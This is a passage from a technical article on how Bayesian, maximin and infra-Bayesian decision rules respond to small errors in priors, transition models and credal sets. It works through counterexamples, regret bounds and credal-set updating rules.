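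Evidence can also rule out remote outliers. Suppose that in the n² example, a sensor with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 reads 0. The reading multiplies the odds on the value 100 by e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, and the best estimate returns to almost exactly 0. Kadane and Srinivasan build this protection into their assumptions by requiring the loss times the likelihood of the data to be bounded. They also restate a theorem by Salinetti for the case where the agent keeps its old decision and only the truth varies. Under mild conditions, the problem is stable exactly when the agent can find near-optimal decisions that stay within a bounded range along every converging sequence of beliefs. In the n² example without the sensor, these decisions grow without bound. For smooth, strictly convex losses, Kadane and Srinivasan show that stability makes the best decision differentiable in the prior, so small errors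 move it roughly in proportion.

### Stanca's condition on the menu

Stanca shows that the best attainable value changes continuously with the belief, even under weak convergence, if the menu of options is compact. Each option is a bounded, continuous function from states to outcomes, and the distance between two options is the largest gap between their outcomes in any state. In the estimation problem, the options are not bounded because the loss has no limit, and the menu is not compact because the agent may guess any number.

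Stanca also characterises continuity of the value using choices that an outsider could in principle observe. Consider an investor with logarithmic utility, a safe asset that pays ⅓ and a risky asset whose payoff is uniform between 0 and 1. The best portfolio puts about 71.6% in the risky asset. An analyst cannot easily change the investor's belief slightly, but can change the options slightly, for example by making the risky asset pay exactly 1 in a few states. The analyst chooses those states so that each adjusted option has the same expected utility as the original option would have had under the new belief. Stanca proves that the value is continuous exactly when near-optimal choices from such adjusted menus can converge to an original optimum.

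Another result gives the rate at which the value changes as the agent mixes a little of another belief into its own. If the best option is unique, the rate is that option's expected utility under the other belief minus its expected utility under the current belief. An agent that is 99.5% confident of safety proceeds and expects 0.5. Mixing in certainty of safety raises the value at a rate of 0.5, while mixing in certainty of danger lowers it at a rate of 99.5. Stanca defines sensitivity as the largest such rate in absolute size, but the working formula omits the absolute value and would give 0.5 here instead of 99.5. The paper's applications, which rank heavy-tailed beliefs as more robust, use this formula, so they measure exposure to good news but not to bad news.

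### Sensors that are too exact

Kadane and Chuang's theorem on bounded losses does not extend to agents that receive an observation before acting, because these agents choose a policy that may respond abruptly to the observation. Kara and Yüksel show this with an *erasure channel*, a sensor that sometimes loses the signal. The unknown number is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Half the time the sensor reports it exactly, and otherwise it reports 0. The loss is the squared error.

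An agent with the correct belief knows that a reading of 1 is genuine. After a reading of 0, it assigns a probability of ⅓ to the number being 1 and guesses ⅓. Its expected loss is ½ × 1/9 + ¼ × 4/9 = 1/6.

Now suppose the agent believes the lower possibility is 1/n instead of 0. Under this belief, a reading of 0 can only mean that the signal was lost, so the agent guesses the midpoint, which approaches ½ as n grows. It expects to be off by about ½ half the time, for an expected loss of 1/8. In reality, a reading of 0 occurs three-quarters of the time and the guess of ½ is off by ½ each time, so the actual expected loss is ¾ × ¼ = 3/16.

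| Policy and belief | Expected loss as n grows |
|---|---|
| Policy for the wrong belief, judged by that belief | 1/8 |
| Best policy for the truth | 1/6 |
| Policy for the wrong belief, judged by the truth | 3/16 |

The extra expected loss from the mismatch approaches 3/16 − 1/6 = 1/48 rather than zero. Kara and Yüksel also print 3/16 as the best expected loss under the nearby beliefs, which is too high because their calculation treats a reading of 0 as certain when the number is 1/n, although its probability is only ½. Correcting this doesn't change their conclusion, and it removes a conflict with another of their theorems, under which the best expected loss under nearby beliefs cannot stay above the best loss at the limit for a sensor like this one.

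The counterexample works because an exact sensor can distinguish states that are arbitrarily close together. If the number is 0, the reading is always 0, but if it is 0.001, the reading is 0.001 half the time. The total variation distance between the two distributions of readings is ½, however close the two numbers are. Gaussian noise removes this effect. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the total variation distance between readings from 0 and 0.001 is only about 0.04, and it goes to zero as the numbers get closer.

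Kara and Yüksel prove that the extra loss from using a wrong prior goes to zero as the prior converges weakly to the truth, provided that the distribution of readings changes continuously in total variation with the state, the loss is bounded and continuous, and the set of actions is compact. The result extends to discounted multi-step problems if the state's transitions are also continuous. But when the sensor noise is very small, the extra loss still rises steeply with the error in the prior. If the noise has a standard deviation of one millionth, an agent whose belief is off by 0.001 does about as badly as it would with an exact sensor.

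If the prior is close to the truth in total variation, the extra loss from planning with it is limited, whatever the sensor. This is because an observation cannot increase the total variation distance between two beliefs when each covers the state and the reading jointly. For a discounted problem, Kara and Yüksel's bound on the extra loss is 4LD/(1 − γ), where L is the largest loss in one step, D is the distance between the prior and the truth, and γ is the discount factor. Their paper defines the distance as twice D, so its formula has a 2 in place of the 4. With L = 1, D = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the extra loss is at most 0.4, while the total discounted loss can be as high as 100.

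### Beliefs learned from samples

An agent that estimates its prior from data usually gets only weak convergence, and a variant of another Kara and Yüksel example shows how bad the resulting decisions can be. The agent must guess an unknown number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Half the time the sensor reports the number exactly, and otherwise it reports an unrelated random number from the same range. The best guess is halfway between the reading and ½, and its expected loss is 1/16.

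Suppose the agent does not know the distribution, so it takes a million past values and gives each a probability of one millionth. A new value will almost surely differ from all of them, so when the sensor reports it exactly, the agent concludes that the reading is random and guesses the average of its samples, about ½. Its expected loss is about 1/12, a third higher than the best possible, and using a billion samples would not reduce it.

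There are several ways to fix this. If the sensor's noise is smooth, the agent's loss converges to the best possible as the data grow. If the true distribution has a density, the agent can smooth its samples into a density estimate, and suitable estimators converge in total variation. Kara and Yüksel also consider restricting the agent to policies whose losses vary gradually. The agent then does as well in the limit as the best such policy, which may be worse than the best policy overall. These fixes are unnecessary if the number has only finitely many possible values, because weak and total variation convergence are then equivalent.

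*Setwise convergence* lies between these two kinds of convergence. It requires the probability of each fixed event to converge, but not necessarily at the same rate for all events. It is not sufficient either. Kara and Yüksel divide the interval into ever finer strips and take beliefs that put all their probability on every other strip. These beliefs converge setwise to the uniform distribution, but with the same half-exact sensor the mismatch cost approaches 5/432, or about 0.012.

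### Errors about how the world changes

An agent may also be wrong about the transition probabilities. It can then choose badly even if its model converges to the truth in total variation for each action. Suppose an agent can set a dial to any u between 0 and 1, and the true probability of an accident is 1 − u/2. The best setting is u = 1, where the risk is 50%. The agent's nth model is correct except at u = 1/n, where it puts the risk at zero, so the agent chooses that setting. The true risk there approaches 100% as n grows, even though the model is exactly right at any fixed setting once n is large enough.

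Optimising over the dial selects the one setting where the model is wrong. To exclude such cases, the model has to converge along every converging sequence of actions, a condition called *continuous convergence*. With finitely many actions this adds nothing, since a converging sequence of actions eventually stops changing. *Robustness to incorrect system models in stochastic control* (2018) contains the original theorems and counterexamples, and Kara and Yüksel survey the results in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (2024). The table covers discounted problems with bounded losses and combines the survey with their earlier results on priors.

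| How the estimate approaches the truth | Error in the prior | Error in the transition probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly | Not enough in general; enough with a smooth sensor and continuous losses and transitions | Not enough in general; enough with continuous convergence in both states and actions, a smooth sensor, and continuous losses and transitions |
| Setwise | Not enough in general | Not enough in general |
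| In total variation | Enough | Not enough in general; enough with continuous convergence in actions |

The results for weak convergence matter most in practice, because models learned from data generally converge only weakly. Total variation is also too strict for deterministic systems, because any error in the next position, however small, counts as the largest possible, as it did with the length of the rod earlier. *Robustness to Incorrect Models and Data-Driven Learning in Average-Cost Optimal Stochastic Control* (2020) gives an example where the transition probabilities never converge in total variation but the optimal cost still converges.

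Errors in a model also affect how the agent updates its beliefs. But if the model is right and only the prior is wrong, a theorem in the survey bounds how quickly the agent recovers. Let a be the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions from any two states, and b the smallest overlap between the distributions of readings. If (1 − a)(2 − b) is below 1, the expected total variation distance between the agent's belief and the correct one shrinks at each step to at most that fraction of its previous value. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the fraction is 0.6, so after ten steps at most about 0.6% of the original error is left in expectation. The theorem requires the agent's prior to give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the true prior.

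If an agent's model is wrong, every belief update adds new error. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) splits the belief error at each step into error from the observation model, error from the transition model, and error carried over from the previous step. If each update carries over 0.6 of the previous error and adds at most 0.01, the total never exceeds 0.01/(1 − 0.6) = 0.025 for an agent that starts with the right prior. If the old error didn't shrink, the total could keep growing.

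*Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (2025) extends this to performance. Under regularity conditions, it bounds the agent's loss, with explicit constants, in terms of the errors in the agent's prior and model. Updating with the wrong model adds only terms of the same order as the model error. For problems that meet the conditions, a designer can therefore work out how accurate the model has to be.

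### Long horizons

The bounds for discounted problems contain the factor 1/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. If the agent cares only about its average loss over an infinite future, a tiny error in its beliefs can account for all of that loss.

Kara and Yüksel give an example in which an object's distance from 0 doubles at every step. The agent has to guess the object's position without any useful observation, and the loss treats positions beyond 1 or −1 as 1 or −1. (Their printed loss function omits the sign for distant positions, which would let the agent avoid the loss entirely.) If the object starts at exactly 0, it stays there, and the average loss is 0. If it starts one millionth to the left or right with equal probability, it passes 1 or −1 after 20 steps. The best guess is still 0, but the long-run average loss is 1. The mismatch cost is zero because no policy could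 do better, but an agent certain that the object started at 0 would wrongly expect an average loss of 0.

Discounting makes the loss in this example continuous, but the loss falls very slowly as the initial error shrinks. With γ = 0.99, an initial error of one millionth still gives a normalised loss (the total multiplied by 1 − γ) of about 0.82. Reducing that to 0.01 would require an initial error of about 10⁻¹³⁸.

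Errors in transition probabilities can have the same effect. Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 per step while it runs and has a probability ε of breaking permanently at each step. Its long-run average reward is 1 if ε is zero, but 0 if ε is even slightly higher, because the machine eventually breaks. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* describes the same kind of jump, except that the small probability is in the agent's policy rather than in the machine.

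Because of this jump, a slightly wrong belief can lead an agent to a worse choice. Suppose the machine also has a slow mode that earns 0.5 per step and never breaks it. An agent that believes ε is zero runs the machine at full speed. If ε is actually one in a billion, the agent earns a long-run average of 0 per step instead of 0.5.

With discounting, the normalised value of running at full speed is

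(1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − ε)),

which is continuous in ε. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001 it is about 0.91, so full speed is still the better choice, and it remains so until ε reaches about 1%. With γ = 0.9999 and the same ε, the value is only 0.09, and the slow mode is better.

Making the breakdown reversible has almost the same effect on value as discounting. If a broken machine restarts with probability r at each step, its long-run average is r/(r + ε), which is also about 0.91 when r = 0.01 and ε = 0.001. *Robustness to Incorrect Models and Data-Driven Learning in Average-Cost Optimal Stochastic Control* uses a general condition of this kind, *uniform ergodicity*, which requires the effect of the starting state to fade at some minimum rate under every policy. The paper also proves continuity without this condition if the optimal policies do not depend on time and change smoothly with the state,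 with a common limit on how abruptly they can change.

Unlike repair, discounting does nothing about the breakdown itself. Whatever the discount factor, the machine eventually breaks with probability 0 when ε = 0 and probability 1 when ε > 0. At ε = 0.001, the agent with γ = 0.99 is right by its own standard to run at full speed, even though the machine has a 63% chance of breaking within 1,000 steps.

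## Worst-case rules and changes to the set of hypotheses

Each agent so far acted on a single distribution, and small errors in that distribution caused the problems. An agent can instead hold a credal set and choose by the maximin rule, which gives it a guarantee that holds whichever distribution in the set is true. The guarantee changes smoothly as the set moves, but adding one far-fetched hypothesis can move the set a long way.

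### Maximin expected utility

The standard foundation for the rule comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. They start from an agent's preferences between *acts*, which are functions from states to outcomes. Their axioms hold exactly when the agent ranks every act f by

J(f) = the minimum, over all P in C, of the expected utility of f under P,

where C is a closed and convex set of distributions. Two of the axioms distinguish this rule from ordinary expected utility:

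- *Certainty-independence*: mixing two acts with the same constant outcome, in the same proportions, never changes which one the agent prefers. Expected utility requires this for mixtures with any third act.
- *Uncertainty aversion*: if two acts are equally good, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either.

Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions, and a correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball pays 1. A bet on either colour has a worst-case expected payoff of 0. Tossing a fair coin to choose the colour gives an expected payoff of 0.5 whatever is in the urn, so a maximin agent strictly prefers the coin toss. An expected-utility maximiser that is indifferent between the two bets is also indifferent between either bet and the coin toss.

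Gilboa and Schmeidler also show that the preferences determine C uniquely, unless the agent is indifferent between all acts. Adding a distribution from outside C therefore changes at least one preference.

How large can the change be? In *A Continuous Updating Rule for Imprecise Probabilities*, Cattaneo proves that the Hausdorff distance between two credal sets equals the largest change in worst-case expected payoff, over all payoffs between −1 and 1. In terms of total variation distance, which Cattaneo doubles, the result implies that for any action

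change in worst-case value ≤ (highest payoff − lowest payoff) × Hausdorff distance.

This holds because the new set has a member within the Hausdorff distance D of the old set's worst member for the action. Shifting probability D between outcomes can raise the expected payoff by at most the payoff range times D, so the action's worst case can rise by no more than that. Swapping the two sets shows that it can fall by no more than that either. The same limit applies to the highest worst case on the menu, by the argument used earlier for expected utility.

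The action can still flip. Suppose the probability that a system is safe lies between 98.9% and 99.5%, with the same payoffs as before. Proceeding has a worst-case expected payoff of −0.1, so the agent waits. If better testing raises the lower end to 99.1%, the worst case becomes 0.1 and the agent proceeds. This change of 0.2 is the largest the bound allows, since the sets are 0.2 percentage points apart and the payoff range is 100. Switching to proceeding raises the accident risk from zero to between 0.5% and 0.9%.

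Maximin agents often choose to randomise, as with the urn, but their choices can still jump. If the chance of red is between 49.9% and 60%, the best plan is to toss a fair coin, which guarantees 0.5. If it is between 50.1% and 60%, the best plan is to always bet on red, which guarantees 0.501.

### Adding one hypothesis

Adding a distribution Q to a credal set moves the set by the distance from Q to the nearest distribution already in it, as with the single dissenting estimate earlier. Q's plausibility makes no difference, because a credal set does not weight its members.

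Suppose an agent's main model puts the chance of safety at 99.9%, so proceeding is worth 0.9. Someone now proposes a catastrophe model, under which an accident is certain and proceeding is worth −99. A Bayesian who gives the new model a weight of 0.1% values proceeding at

0.999 × 0.9 + 0.001 × (−99) ≈ 0.80,

and still proceeds. It would wait only if the weight exceeded about 0.9%. A maximin agent that admits the catastrophe model to its set values proceeding at −99 and waits. The Bayesian's belief has moved by 0.1 percentage points, while the maximin agent's set has moved by 99.9.

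The maximin agent's reaction can be defended on the grounds that if nobody has any basis for choosing between weights of 0.1% and 5%, the Bayesian's decision rests on an arbitrary number. But the maximin agent's own decision depends on who was allowed to add models to the list. Suppose someone else proposes a model in which the system is urgently needed and waiting leads to a loss of 150. Launching now has the better worst case, at −99, so the agent proceeds even though the launch is certain to fail under one of its models. A plausibility cutoff could exclude both models, but it would introduce a new discontinuity at the cutoff.

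Adding a model changes no decision if the model is a mixture of old members, which leaves the set unchanged, or if it is milder than the existing worst case for every action. But hypotheses about long histories tend to be far apart in total variation, even if they sound similar. If one hypothesis gives a coin a 50% chance of heads and another gives it 51%, the distance between their predictions is about 0.08 for 100 tosses and about 0.998 for 100,000, because with that many tosses one can almost always tell from the number of heads which hypothesis is right. For a bet on only the next toss, the worst case changes by just one percentage point of the stake, so the general bound is very loose. The bound is close to the actual change only when payoffs depend on events to which the hypotheses assign very different probabilities, as is the case with a catastrophe model.

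### Contamination sets

An agent can also take catastrophes into account without making them full members of its set. In a *contamination set*, the agent keeps its main model P and mixes in every possible alternative Q at a fixed weight ε:

(1 − ε)P + εQ, for all Q.

For any action, the least favourable Q puts all its probability on the action's worst state. The worst-case value is therefore

(1 − ε) × (expected utility under P) + ε × (lowest payoff),

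which is expected utility at ε = 0 and pure worst-case reasoning at ε = 1. In the example, proceeding is worth 0.9 − 99.9ε. At ε = 0.1% this is 0.80, the same as for the Bayesian, because the least favourable Q is the catastrophe model itself.

Changing ε moves the set by at most the same amount in Hausdorff distance, so the worst-case value changes smoothly. The chosen action still flips at an ε of about 0.9%. But adding a new model of the same states makes no difference, because the set already contains every such model at weight ε.

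Choosing ε is difficult. The agent's guarantee fails if an alternative deserves more weight than ε, and the worst-case value is sensitive to the lowest payoff. If some state that P rules out would bring a loss of 99,999 instead of 99, the agent waits whenever ε exceeds 0.0009%. If payoffs have no lower limit, the worst-case value is minus infinity for every positive ε.

### Changes in the description of the problem

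A designer can also add things other than hypotheses. In *Games Against Nature*, a 1951 RAND Corporation memorandum that appeared in print in 1954, John Milnor studied how decision rules respond to other changes. Milnor's agent knows the payoff of every option in every state but has no probabilities for the states. The maximin rule then compares the options' lowest payoffs, which amounts to using a credal set that contains every distribution over the states.

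| Option | System is safe | System is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 3 | −2 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

Maximin selects waiting, because the worst payoff is 0 for waiting and −2 for proceeding. *Equal weighting*, which treats all states as equally likely, selects proceeding, because its average payoff is 0.5, compared with 0 for waiting. *Minimax regret* measures how far each option falls short of the best option in each state, and selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. It also selects proceeding, because the largest shortfall is 2 for proceeding and 3 for waiting.

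Now make three changes to the table, one at a time:

- Split "unsafe" into "software fault" and "hardware fault", with the same payoffs in each. The average payoff of proceeding falls to (3 − 2 − 2)/3 = −⅓, and equal weighting switches to waiting.
- Add the option of betting against the system, which pays 4 if it is unsafe and −10 if it is safe. Proceeding can now fall short by 6, waiting by 4 and the bet by 13. Minimax regret switches from proceeding to waiting, although it rejects the new option.
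- Have an insurer pay the agent 5 if the system is unsafe, whatever the agent does. The lowest payoff from proceeding becomes 3 and the lowest from waiting is still 0, so maximin switches to proceeding.

| Change | Maximin | Equal weighting | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate a state | Unaffected | Can reverse | Unaffected |
| Add an option | Unaffected | Unaffected | Can reverse |
| Add the same payment to every option in one state | Can reverse | Unaffected | Unaffected |

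Every reasonable rule can be affected by at least one of the three changes. Milnor proved that if a rule must rank all options, ignore the labels of states and options, and prefer an option that is better in every state, then only equal weighting is unaffected by added options and common payments. Roughly, under these conditions, shifting payoff from one state to another cannot affect an option's rank, so only its total payoff can matter. But duplicating a state can change how equal weighting ranks the options.

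All three rules satisfy Milnor's continuity axiom. It requires that if one option is strictly better than another along a converging sequence of payoff tables, it is not strictly worse at the limit. The axiom allows a tie at the limit and a reversal on the other side, so it is compatible with every flip described above.

The duplication test also applies to lists of hypotheses. Suppose an agent gives equal prior weight to each of ten models, one of which predicts a catastrophe. If an engineer splits that model into two variants that differ only in irrelevant details, the weight on catastrophe rises from 10% to about 18%. The split doesn't change the set of predictions a maximin agent considers. Maximin is therefore unaffected by how finely the designers divide their hypotheses, though it depends heavily on the most extreme one they include.

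### Infra-Bayesian agents

*Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of learning agents that apply maximin to credal sets. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing it in 2020. It is meant to relax the condition that the truth must be among the agent's hypotheses. The real world is too complicated to meet this condition, partly because it contains other agents as complex as the learner.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes only part of the environment. For each action, it gives a credal set of possible outcome distributions but does not specify which one applies. Appel and Kosoy (2025) give the example of a household robot in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements fairly well, but it has only a set of possibilities for the people around it, who may react to what it did earlier. In the full theory, each distribution also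 has a scale factor and an offset, which matter for updating.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways these agents can combine hypotheses, called classical and Knightian mixtures. (Economists call uncertainty without probabilities "Knightian", after Frank Knight.) A classical mixture gives the hypotheses weights and averages their worst cases, while a Knightian mixture merges their sets and takes the lowest value. Adding the catastrophe model from earlier to a classical mixture with a weight of 0.1% lowers the value of proceeding from 0.9 to 0.80, but adding it to a Knightian mixture lowers that value to −99. So an infra-Bayesian agent does not have to react sharply to every new hypothesis, but its designer has to decide which hypotheses get weights.

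### Combining claims by intersection

An agent may also learn that two partial descriptions are both true. The natural way to combine them is to keep only the distributions in both sets. *Infra-Bayesian Logic*, an attempt to build a formal language for such hypotheses, shows that this operation is discontinuous.

The counterexample uses an unknown number between 0 and 1. One claim is that the number is exactly ½ − 1/n, and the other is that it is exactly ½ + 1/n. As n grows, both claims converge to "exactly ½", if we measure distance in a way that matches weak convergence. For every n, however, no distribution satisfies both claims, so their intersection is empty. At the limit the claims are identical, and their intersection is also "exactly ½". By contrast, "or", which merges two sets and adds all the mixtures, is continuous.

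Inferring a cause from a reading can produce a similar jump. Suppose a gauge shows the true temperature when it is above zero and shows 0 otherwise. Any positive reading, however small, fixes the temperature, but a reading of 0 leaves open every temperature at or below zero.

The article notes that these problems disappear when there are finitely many states. This depends on its sets also containing measures whose total probability is below 1. If a measure is in a set, so is every smaller one. Suppose one forecast puts the chance of rain at exactly 49.9% and another at exactly 50.1%. As ordinary credal sets, the two forecasts don't overlap. In the logic, both sets contain a measure with 49.9% on rain and 49.9% on dry weather, which adds up to 99.8%, so the forecasts count as almost consistent. Different exact claims about a continuous quantity have no such overlap, because each puts all its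 probability on a different point.

The attempted repair extends this tolerance to nearby points. A claim that the number is exactly x also allows a measure at any other point y, with total probability up to 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance from x to y. The claims "exactly 0.49" and "exactly 0.51" therefore both allow a measure of about 0.99 at ½. As the two claimed values get closer, the total probability allowed at their midpoint approaches 1. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* proves that intersection is continuous under this repair.

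It was not enough for each operation to be continuous, though, because a logic has to chain operations. The article first required that no operation increase the distance between its inputs, so that small differences stay small however long the chain is. Intersection violates this requirement even after the repair. In a two-state example, inputs that are ½ apart have intersections that are ⅔ apart, so the operation stretches distances by a factor of 4/3. (The article prints 3/2, which does not match the distances it gives.) If every step can stretch distances by 4/3, ten steps can multiply a small difference by about 18.

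Allowing operations to stretch distances by a factor of up to 2 causes a different failure. Halving a number and then doubling it gives back the same number, so translating a claim through both steps should leave it unchanged. But under the repaired definition, the claim "exactly 0" admits a measure of at most 0.6 at the point ⅔ before the translation and at least 0.75 after it. An agent's belief would depend on which units it had used along the way. The article reports finding no version that worked for the full logic. It instead uses a simpler logic over finite sets, which covers all its example environments.

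When claims are less exact, small changes in them usually have little effect on the result of combining them. If one instrument places a number between 0.47 and 0.51 and another places it between 0.49 and 0.53, a small shift in either range changes the overlap only slightly. The jump occurs when the two ranges barely touch, because a small shift can then leave no overlap at all.

### What the regret bounds guarantee

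The 2025 paper by Appel and Kosoy proves that infra-Bayesian agents can learn. In each of T rounds, the agent picks an action, nature picks a distribution from the set that the true hypothesis assigns to that action, and the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1. Nature may be hostile and may respond to anything the agent has done before. The agent's regret is

T × (maximin value of the true hypothesis) − (expected total reward),

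in the worst environment that the hypothesis allows. If several hypotheses are true, the bound applies to each of them. Suppose an arm of a slot machine always pays 0.65 on average. "It pays at least 0.4" and "it pays at least 0.6" are then both true, and the agent's average reward approaches at least 0.6 in the long run. The theorem promises nothing about the remaining 0.05.

A more familiar standard compares the agent with the best action in hindsight, but for some problems of this type, regret by that standard grows exponentially with the length of an episode. With the weaker standard, Appel and Kosoy get regret proportional to √T, up to logarithmic factors, for bandits with linear constraints and for repeated episodes with finitely many states and actions. The agent's average shortfall per round then shrinks by a factor of about ten when T grows a hundredfold.

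The truth has to satisfy at least one hypothesis after every possible history and for every action. This is far weaker than requiring an exact model of the world, but the theorem still does not apply if the true distribution lies even slightly outside every set. A designer can extend the guarantee to cover errors of up to D by widening each set by D in total variation, provided that the agent can still learn the widened hypotheses. Since rewards range from 0 to 1, the continuity bound above implies that this lowers the guaranteed reward by at most D per round. Appel and Kosoy similarly widen sets in one of their proofs to cover infinitely many hypotheses with a finite list.

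Adding a hypothesis to the agent's list is also much less drastic than adding a distribution to one of its sets. For a finite list of N hypotheses, the bound on estimation error contains the term ln(2N/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. Going from 1,000 hypotheses to 1,001 increases this term by only 0.001. A new hypothesis can still make learning harder if it leads to different actions but is difficult to tell apart from the others. A separate term in the bound measures this difficulty.

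In the linear setting, each hypothesis is the set of probability distributions that satisfy some linear constraints. The regret bound contains the factor 1/sine + 1, where "sine" measures the angle at which the constraints cross the boundary of the set of all distributions. The guarantee weakens as the sine shrinks, with the factor rising from 11 at a sine of 0.1 to 101 at 0.01. If the constraints only graze the boundary, the bound is infinite, and a tiny shift in the constraints could leave no distribution that satisfies them.

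*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) excludes such hypotheses by assuming a cutoff S above zero. Any point that satisfies the constraints but lies outside the space of outcomes must be at least S times as far from that space as it is from the nearest allowed outcome. For a line crossing a disc of radius 1, the largest possible S is half the length of the line's segment inside the disc. A line at distance 0.6 from the centre allows S = 0.8, one at 0.99 allows only 0.14, and a tangent allows no S above zero. With S fixed, an outcome that violates the constraints slightly can fall short of the guaranteed reward only by a proportionally small amount. This removes the discontinuity, but when S is small the shortfall can still grow quickly with the size of the violation, and the regret bound grows with 1/S.

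The paper's main contribution is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. Appel and Kosoy do not address computing time. The algorithm's regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, which no algorithm can substantially improve on. The learner maintains an ellipsoid that represents the constraints it has inferred so far, and plays the action that looks best under optimistic assumptions about them. It enlarges the ellipsoid when the average outcome falls too far outside it, which happens about log T times. Kosoy and Pathak credit OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with improving their regret bound from T^(2/3) to √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that reduces the bound from 10,000 to 1,000.

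The problem is tractable only in a narrow case, where actions and outcomes each form a ball and rewards and constraints are linear. If outcomes form a simplex, the natural shape for probabilities over finitely many outcomes, the problem becomes NP-hard, so it almost certainly has no polynomial-time solution. It also becomes NP-hard if the actions form a general polytope. In both cases, finding the best action is hard even when the hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak give another example in which finding the best action for a known hypothesis is easy but learning the hypothesis is hard.

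### Experiments against classical learners

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, for small problems in which the state doesn't change. They checked that it behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent when its set contains a single distribution, then tested it on three problems.

In the first, one arm of a slot machine pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change every round, possibly in response to the agent. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of a payout. Its regret is at most 0.3 per round, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always picks the first arm. This is weak evidence against Bayesian agents, because the Bayesians in the comparison are certain of one extreme combination of the allowed probabilities.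 As the paper acknowledges, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pick the second arm.

The second problem is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put 10 dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a visible dollar behind. In expected dollars, leaving the visible dollar is worth 10 times the predictor's accuracy, and taking both is worth 11 minus that amount, so leaving it is better when the accuracy is above 55%. The infra-Bayesian agent correctly switches at that point. But it knows the entire set-up, including the accuracy, so the result tests how the program represents predictors and not the maximin rule.

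The third and most informative problem is the *trap bandit*. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a 1,000 loss on each pull. The reported figures imply that this chance is 1% and each run lasts 100 rounds. The Bayesian agents assign a prior probability to the world being risky. The infra-Bayesian agent keeps both possibilities in its set without weighting them, but has an ordinary prior over which arm gives the reward more often.

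| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agents in the table always take the action that currently looks best. Other versions explore by Thompson sampling, which acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior. Given the wrong prior, they did about as badly, with a median regret of 595.2.

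The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the disaster that a badly wrong prior causes, but a Bayesian with the right prior does equally well in the risky world and far better in the safe one. A regret of 39.6 corresponds to pulling the worse arm 99 times out of 100. The infra-Bayesian agent's worst case is always the risky world, so it acts almost as if it were certain of the trap.

The two priors in the experiment are extreme, but the Bayesian's behaviour depends mainly on which side of a threshold its prior falls. Avoiding the higher-reward arm loses 0.4 per pull in a safe world, while pulling it loses 9.6 in a risky one. For a single pull by an agent that knows which arm has the higher reward, the choice flips when the chance of a risky world is 4%. A prior of 3% would therefore lead to much the same initial choice as a prior of 1%, and a prior of 5% to the same choice as 99%. The infra-Bayesian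 agent has no such threshold, but it avoids the trapped arm only if its set of hypotheses includes the risky world. If the designers left that world out, the agent would pull the trapped arm and could not learn from the resulting losses, because none of its remaining hypotheses would allow for them.

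## Updating a set of probabilities on new evidence

Before a maximin agent learns anything new, its worst-case value changes smoothly as its credal set changes. This can fail once the agent updates on evidence, because the standard ways of updating a credal set can turn a tiny difference between two sets into a large one. The agent's worst-case value can then jump along with its action, so its choice can flip without the two options ever being tied.

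### Natural and regular extension

The obvious way to update a credal set on evidence E is to condition every member on E. But conditioning is undefined for any member that gave E probability zero, because it would require dividing by zero. Imprecise probability theory has two standard updating rules, which treat such members differently.

*Natural extension* works as follows:

1. Find the lowest probability that any member gives to E.
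2. If it is above zero, condition every member on E.
3. If it is zero, replace the whole set with the *vacuous* set, which contains every distribution that is certain of E. This represents complete ignorance about everything E leaves open.

*Regular extension* is less drastic:

1. Discard the members that give E probability zero.
2. Condition the rest on E.
3. Use the vacuous set only if no members remain.

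The two rules can differ only if some members give E probability zero and others do not.

Cattaneo proves that both rules are continuous at every credal set whose lowest probability for E is above zero. A short calculation shows that if two distributions are δ apart in total variation and both give E a probability of at least b, their conditioned versions are at most δ/b apart. Two credal sets at Hausdorff distance D are therefore at most D/b apart after the update. With D = 0.001 and b = 10%, this bound is 0.01. With b = 0.1%, it is 1, the largest possible distance, so it gives no information. Cattaneo also shows that both rules can be discontinuous when the lowest probability is zero and the highest is not.

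### A jump at x = 2

Cattaneo's proof is the earlier example in which a quantity has a prior mean of at least x and the agent learns that its value is 1 or 3, not 2. Let a be the probability of 1 and c the probability of 3. The prior mean is 2 + c − a, so members must satisfy c − a ≥ x − 2. After the evidence, a member's mean is

2 + (c − a)/(c + a).

If x is above 2, the numerator is at least x − 2 and the denominator is at most 1, so the lowest updated mean is x. If x is below 2, the lowest updated mean is 1, because c can then be zero while a is not. At exactly x = 2, regular extension gives 2 and natural extension gives 1.

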